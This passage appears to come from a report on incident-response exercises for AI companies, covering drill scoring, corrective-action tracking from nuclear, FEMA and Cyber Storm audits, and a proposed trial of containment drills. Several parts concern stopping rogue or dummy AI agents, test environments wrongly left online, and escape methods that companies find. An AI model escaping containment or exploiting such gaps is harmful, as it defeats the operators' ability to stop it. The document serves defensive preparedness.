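A manager whose team is scored has a reason to choose an easy scenario. Extra drills can also raise the score. In the nuclear guidance's example, another drill with 12 successes out of 12 would raise the plant's score from 89.3% to 90.6% and its rating to green, although all nine failures would remain. NRC considered limiting the number of opportunities that count, but decided that encouraging extra practice was an advantage. That decision is reasonable if the extra drills are as hard as the ones staff failed.

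One remedy is to have an outsider approve the scenario. Under NRC's *Exercise Evaluation–Scenario Review* (2026), inspectors check that the scenario for a nuclear plant's main exercise, held every two years, lets staff demonstrate key skills. They do this before the exercise takes place. An AI company could ask an external evaluator to do the same, or at least an engineer who doesn't report to the manager responsible for the response. But an external evaluator may not know the company's systems well enough to recognise an easy scenario, and an engineer from the company may be reluctant to embarrass a colleague.

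A company could also send the same strong team to every exercise. NRC's staff worried that plants could coach a small group through "dress rehearsals" and assess only the final performance. They added a second indicator, the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill, exercise or real event in the past two years, with a threshold of 80%. An AI company could easily calculate the same figure for its on-call rota, but it would count people who attended without making any difficult decisions.

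Candour can also lower a score. An engineer who admits that a colleague whispered the answer turns a success into a failure, and an evaluator who suggests an improvement may turn a P into an S. Companies can reduce the pressure to hide problems by keeping scores out of pay and promotion decisions and by not scoring tabletop exercises meant to find faults. They can also judge the debrief, as NRC inspectors do when they observe a plant's critique of its own exercise to see whether staff recognise their mistakes.

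This check works only when an independent observer saw the exercise. In 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved inspecting drill evaluation every two years instead of every year, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). No regulator makes even that check on AI companies that score themselves. Staff may also doubt a promise that scores won't affect their careers, especially if executives see the results with names attached.

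Timing a team can encourage it to act before it understands the problem. The nuclear indicator discourages this by requiring decisions to be accurate as well as fast. The score sheet counts false stops, so the exercise needs to include some harmless alerts. Evaluators should also accept reasonable decisions that the scenario's writers did not expect. Under the nuclear guidance, they judge whether a classification suited the event as staff saw it, and record their reasons if the exercise departs from the script.

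But counting false stops can make people too slow to stop an agent. Some nuclear industry representatives had a similar concern about another indicator, which counts unplanned reactor shutdowns, including manual ones. They feared that it would make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should. The NRC tested a replacement for six months but kept the original, partly because the replacement would probably have missed some shutdowns. That decision doesn't show that the fear was unfounded.

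An AI company should not aim for zero false stops. If its rule is to pause any run that staff can't show to be harmless within 30 minutes, an engineer who follows the rule and pauses a harmless run has done the job correctly. The company should still count false stops, because a high total may mean that its alerts are poor, but it shouldn't hold them against engineers who followed the rule. The acceptable number depends on how much a lost run costs and how much harm a missed incident could do, and exercise scores don't measure either.

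## Learning from exercises and checking that they work

A company can use scores to find weaknesses in its response, but its next response improves only if somebody fixes them. Audits of US government exercises suggest that agencies eventually close most of the corrective actions they write. The audits are much weaker evidence that the underlying problems are gone, because an agency can close an action without carrying it out.

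### Problems that recur in after-action reports

*Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2012) analysed 91 reports on real emergencies, mostly from state and local health departments. Fifty-five concerned the 2009–10 influenza pandemic, and 36 concerned Hurricanes Katrina, Gustav and Ike. The 32 reports that covered the running of emergency operations centres contained 179 descriptions of problems. The most common problem was confusion about roles and responsibilities, with 42 descriptions (23%). It accounted for 26% of the descriptions in the pandemic reports and 18% in the hurricane reports.

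Role confusion is therefore a good problem to test in any exercise. But the study can't show that agencies fail to learn, because it did not follow any agency from one emergency to the next. One health department might have fixed the problem after 2009 while another had it for the first time.

Donahue and Tuohy (2006), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, were more pessimistic. They reviewed reports on large incidents from the previous two decades, excluding exercises, and spent a day with 11 experienced incident managers. Both sources pointed to problems in command, communications, planning, resources and public relations. A fire chief from Oklahoma City said his department thought it had learned from the 1995 bombing, but then had "the same problems all over again" in its next major incident.

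His account is stronger evidence than Donahue and Tuohy's review of reports, because it concerns one organisation that tried to change. Donahue and Tuohy already suspected that lessons recur when they began, and they did not code the reports formally. Their categories are also so broad that "planning" or "communications" would come up in a report on almost any disaster, and some reports listed them as successes.

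### How many corrective actions agencies close

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has counted corrective actions after several exercises and one hurricane. The first row of the table comes from its *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), and the last three rows come from its *Emergency Preparedness* (2014), which covered five departments.

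| Event | Date of count | Actions completed or closed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Storm I, a national cyber exercise, February 2006 | June 2008 | 42 of 66 | 64% |
| The same exercise | September 2010 | 66 of 66 | 100% |
| National exercise on a nuclear attack, 2010 | November 2014 | 98 of 104 | 94% |
| National exercise on an earthquake, 2011 | November 2014 | 73 of 75 | 97% |
| Hurricane Sandy, October 2012 | November 2014 | 63 of 102 | 62% |

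Departments had closed a much smaller share of the actions from Hurricane Sandy, but they had had less time to work on them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took more than four years to complete all the actions from Cyber Storm I, according to GAO's later update.

The figures for Cyber Storm I are the most trustworthy because auditors asked for proof. They refused to count one further action that DHS reported as complete, because DHS could not show them enough evidence. For the other three events, "closed" includes actions that a department declined to carry out or that no longer applied. Some of these closures were sensible, such as when FEMA dropped a study of the national threat-level system after the government replaced that system. But FEMA's database often lacked the detail auditors needed to tell why an action was closed, so the share that departments carried out could be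 well below 94%.

One action for the Department of Energy after Hurricane Sandy was to "leverage technology to improve response and communications". GAO lists this action as closed, although the department was still describing what its new mapping platform "will allow" staff to do.

Finishing every action from an exercise can make a country look more ready than it is. A separate federal review of the threat simulated in the 2010 exercise, an attack with an improvised nuclear bomb, found 136 gaps in the country's ability to respond. By September 2013 the government had fully closed few, if any, of them. Many were harder to fix than a typical exercise finding. For example, work on treatments for radiation sickness was expected to take five to ten years. Departments may close nearly all the actions from an exercise partly because they write actions they know they can finish.

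Retesting fixes is a separate problem. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA’s Implementation of Recommendations from Top Officials 4* (2010) reports that a 2007 exercise about a radioactive "dirty bomb" produced 54 corrective actions, and that planners built ten of them into the next national exercise, in 2009. FEMA had a reasonable explanation for not including more. The 2009 exercise was about stopping terrorists from entering the country, and repeating the same threat every year would leave others untested. Other agencies also held exercises on radiological attacks. An AI company has an easier choice because it can vary its main scenario each year and retest old fixes in short drills.

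### Cyber Storm from 2006 to 2024

Cyber Storm is a series of functional exercises in which US agencies, companies and foreign partners respond to simulated cyberattacks. DHS ran the first two, and CISA now runs the series. More than 2,200 people took part in the ninth exercise, in April 2024. Some of the complaints in CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) were already among the findings GAO reported from the first two exercises.

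| Subject | Cyber Storm I, 2006 | Cyber Storm II, 2008 | Cyber Storm IX, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government roles | Participants needed to understand the coordination groups better | Companies were unsure what the main coordination group did | Federal coordination mechanisms were "not well understood" |
| Sharing information | Several alerts about one issue caused confusion | Information from companies seemed not to reach decision-makers | Companies might report attacks sooner if the government shared more, faster |
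| Knowing whom to call | Participants without existing relationships struggled to find the right contact | One company did not know how to reach the government's cyber response team | Established relationships were "key to effective coordination" |

Some problems found in the first Cyber Storm exercise recurred in the second because nobody had finished fixing them. In Cyber Storm II, in March 2008, an industry participant saw little coordination between the public relations plans of government and companies. By that June, DHS had completed only one of its five planned activities on public communications.

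DHS may have tried and failed to fix the confusion about the main coordination group. It had substantially rewritten the group's procedures by June 2008. If it did so before the March exercise, the new procedures had not made the group's role clear to companies, perhaps because companies had not read them.

By 2024, participants were also using different coordination groups, under a national response plan first published in 2016. The corrections made after 2006 concerned arrangements that the government had since changed, so the confusion in 2024 doesn't show that those corrections were useless.

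Findings can also recur because different people are learning an old lesson. CISA focused the 2024 exercise on food and agriculture, partly to bring in newcomers. HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*, on the exercise planned for autumn 2026, notes that the exercise is where many participants first meet the people they would need in a crisis. Some findings would recur however well everyone performed. People will probably always find it easier to work with someone they know, so recording this does not necessarily identify a fault.

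These three exercises can't show whether a problem disappeared for ten years and then returned. The evidence on Cyber Storm II is also thin, because GAO interviewed representatives of only three federal agencies, three industries and the state governments. The safest conclusion is that an organiser who finds the same fault twice should look up the first corrective action and check whether anyone carried it out, whether it worked, and what has changed since.

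### Why fixes stall

The Inspector General found that some agencies never named anyone to oversee their corrective actions. When the person responsible left, agencies often did not appoint a replacement. FEMA managers admitted that running exercises got more attention than fixing the problems they exposed. FEMA also had no power to make other departments act.

Vague wording makes it easy to complete an action without changing anything. Of the ten actions that planners carried into the 2009 exercise, five began with "consider", "evaluate" or "investigate". An official could consider "the use of virtual tools", decide against it and truthfully report the action as complete. The health reports that Savoia and colleagues studied had similar weaknesses. One agency recommended that it "create a robust crisis emergency response communication plan" but could not describe what the plan would contain.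 Many reports also lacked analysis of the underlying cause, so even a specific recommendation might have addressed the wrong problem.

The managers who spoke to Donahue and Tuohy also said they had even less funding for corrective action and training than for staff and equipment, and that politicians lost interest soon after an incident. Slow reporting makes this worse. DHS's *Cyber Storm II Final Report* is dated July 2009, 16 months after the exercise.

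Another obstacle is fear that written findings will lead to blame or lawsuits. Managers told Donahue and Tuohy that agencies remove detail from their reports because they fear blame, which can leave lessons too general to act on. Lawyers may forbid staff to contribute to a database of mistakes if they expect opponents to use it in court. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security*, a review of research and practice, also lists liability among the barriers. An AI company has the same worry, because a note saying "we knew in March that we couldn't stop every copy" would look very bad in a lawsuit after an incident in June. But without the note, the company would still have known about the fault and would be less likely to have fixed it before the incident.

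Outside pressure seems to help organisations finish the work that follows an exercise. GAO recommended that DHS finish the work from Cyber Storm I before holding its next exercise, and DHS did so. DHS had already done most of it and might have finished anyway, but the recommendation gave it a deadline. DHS had argued that end dates did not suit many of the remaining activities, some of which depended on other organisations. GAO replied that most of the activities were finite and could have end dates.

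Public attention can produce faster change. The managers in Donahue and Tuohy's group recalled that police tactical teams across the United States changed how they respond to gunmen within 18 months of the 1999 Columbine school shooting. They credited public fear, the local police's willingness to admit mistakes, and a network that sent the new procedure to every department. An AI company can't rely on public fear to fix faults it finds privately, so it needs an executive or board member who asks about overdue actions.

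FEMA still had trouble tracking corrective actions years after auditors raised the problem. *FEMA's Management of Corrective Actions and Lessons Learned from National-Level Exercises* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2012), published two years after the Inspector General's first report, found that FEMA lacked clear guidance for tracking corrective actions or deciding which to do first. FEMA accepted the recommendations, which included checking completed actions in an exercise or a real event. In 2020, GAO found that FEMA still had no formal mechanism for tracking corrective actions and had completed after-action reviews for only 29% of disasters from 2017 to 2019. DHS has since set up a system to prioritise after-action reports and set timeframes for them, according to Legis1, which summarised a report by the Congressional Research Service.

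### Turning a vague finding into a corrective action

Suppose an AI company uses the payroll scenario described earlier for a tabletop exercise on 11 January 2027. When the security and research leads disagree about stopping the run, the senior engineer says she would keep phoning the executive named in the plan. Nobody can say what she should do if he doesn't answer. The first draft of the after-action report reads: "Weekend escalation needs improvement. Staff should communicate better about decision rights."

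A more useful version would look like this:

| Part | Corrective action |
|---|---|
| Finding | The plan names one executive who may stop a test run. It does not say who decides if he is unreachable. |
| Cause | The plan's writers assumed that he would always answer his phone, and only his account can approve a stop. |
| Change | If he does not answer within five minutes, the senior engineer on call may stop any test run. Change both the plan and the control panel's permissions. |
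| Owner | Head of infrastructure. Her deputy takes over if she leaves or changes jobs. |
| Resources | Three days of an engineer's time, approved by the head of engineering. |
| Deadline | 12 February 2027 |
| Retest | An unannounced weekend functional exercise by 31 March, with an engineer who missed the tabletop. The executive does not answer. |
| Pass mark | The engineer orders the stop within ten minutes of the alert, and every dummy agent stops within another 15. |
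| Who closes it | An engineer outside the infrastructure team, after seeing the retest. |

The cause matters because changing only the plan would have given the engineer permission to stop the run but no working button. An engineer who missed the tabletop does the retest, because the fix has to work for whoever is on call. If that engineer can't stop the run, the action stays open, even though the head of infrastructure met her deadline.

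The company should reserve this much detail for faults that could delay containment or leave a victim uninformed, not minor ones such as a wrong phone number. It should also limit the number of these actions to what its staff can finish.

### One register for exercises and near misses

The company could record these actions in the same register as its near misses and real incidents, sorted by the control that failed. Suppose engineers in an exercise assume a test environment has no internet access, and nobody knows how to check. A month later, a colleague finds an unused internet connection in another test environment. The register would list both under the same control, which would suggest that nobody routinely checks whether test environments are cut off from the internet. In separate files, they might look like a training problem and a networking mistake.

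Each entry should show whether it came from an exercise, a near miss or a real incident. An organiser can produce 20 exercise findings in a week by holding more exercises, so a combined total would be a poor measure of safety. A rise in reported near misses is also ambiguous, because staff may have become more willing to report them.

The register should separate the outcomes that US departments grouped together as "closed". Five labels would be enough: open, changed but not retested, passed a retest, declined, and no longer relevant. For a declined action, an executive should record the reason and accept the remaining risk. When a problem recurs, the new entry should link to the old one.

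Sharing some entries with other companies could prevent repeated accidents. A supplier's other customers would want a quick warning like the one Irregular gave OpenAI in July 2026. Companies can share the type of fault, how staff noticed it, how long each step of the response took, and whether the fix passed its retest. They should leave out credentials, customer data and employees' names. They should also avoid widely circulating escape methods that work, even after fixing their own systems, because another company may still be vulnerable. They may need to share those details privately with the supplier that has to repair the flaw.

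These limits are a matter of judgement, but aviation offers a model for the reporting system. Donahue and Tuohy describe a system, run jointly by NASA and the US aviation regulator, that takes voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, mechanics and others. The regulator has promised not to use the reports against the people who submit them. AI companies could send reports to a similar neutral body, which would remove identifying details. A promise from that body wouldn't stop a court from demanding the documents. Donahue and Tuohy wanted legal protection for emergency responders' reports for the same reason.

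Confidentiality also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether organizations fix the problems that exercises reveal. According to Legis1, the US government does not publish the results of its national exercises. A company could keep the details confidential and still publish how many serious findings it has, how old they are and how many have passed a retest.

### A trial of the exercises themselves

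A register can show that a company fixes faults, but not that exercises make its teams faster. To find that out, a company could exercise its teams in random order and test all of them before the later teams have had their turn:

1. Every incident team takes an unannounced drill in stopping a set of dummy agents.
2. A computer randomly assigns half the teams to exercise in the next month. The others spend the same amount of time reading the response plan.
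3. Over the following two months, all teams take further unannounced drills.
4. The company compares the two groups' times to contain, then gives the remaining teams their exercise.

Randomly assigning when each team does the exercise reduces the confounding that weakens the insurance and breach-cost studies, and every team still gets the exercise eventually, as in the Scottish maternity trial.

Each drill should be timed from when the organiser pages the team until the last dummy agent stops. An analyst who doesn't know which teams have done the exercise should take the times from the logs. The company should also decide in advance how to treat a team that never finishes, and should analyse each team in the group it was assigned to, even if it misses its exercise.

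The number of drills needed depends on how much containment times vary. There are usually many short times and a few very long ones, so it makes sense to compare their natural logarithms. Halving a time then subtracts the same amount, ln 2 or about 0.69, whether the time falls from 60 minutes to 30 or from 20 to 10. A standard deviation of 1 on this scale would be a lot of variation. If the typical time were 30 minutes, about two-thirds of drills would take between 11 and 82 minutes.

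The usual formula for the number of drills in each group is:

Drills per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ (difference in logs)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false positive if exercises have no effect (5% significance), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). With a standard deviation (SD) of 1, detecting a halving takes 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.48, or about 33 drills per group and 66 in total.

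| Reduction in typical time | Drills per group if SD is 1 | Drills per group if SD is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 33 | 9 |
| A third | 96 | 24 |
| A quarter | 190 | 48 |

Halving is a large effect, and a smaller trial could easily miss a worthwhile improvement. The company can reduce the variation by giving every team a drill of similar difficulty. It should use the first round of drills to estimate the standard deviation before deciding how many more it needs.

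The formula also assumes that the drills are independent, but six drills by one team are not. Suppose 30% of the variation comes from lasting differences between teams. With six teams in each group, however many drills the company ran, they would be equivalent to at most 20 independent drills per group. With 20 teams in each group, three drills per team would be enough. Few AI companies are likely to have 40 incident teams, so several companies might have to run the trial together. Repeated drills before the exercise would reduce the number of teams needed, because analysts could adjust for each team's usual speed.

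This trial would mainly measure the effect of practice. If one team's exercise exposes a fault in the control panel and the company repairs it for everyone, both groups become faster and the difference between them shrinks. Delaying an important safety fix to protect the experiment would be wrong. The company could separately test how well exercises reveal faults by planting ten harmless errors in copies of a response plan, then comparing how many errors teams find in a tabletop exercise with how many they find by reading the plan for the same amount of time.

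The main limit of drills is that they differ from real incidents. Staff know that a dummy agent can't hurt anyone, and they learn from the page that something needs stopping, which may be the hardest thing to recognise in a real incident. As with the Dutch maternity training, better results in simulations may not fully carry over to real emergencies. A company could partly check its drills by seeing whether the teams that contain dummy agents fastest also handle ordinary alerts faster. If they don't, it should change the drills before using them to judge its exercises.
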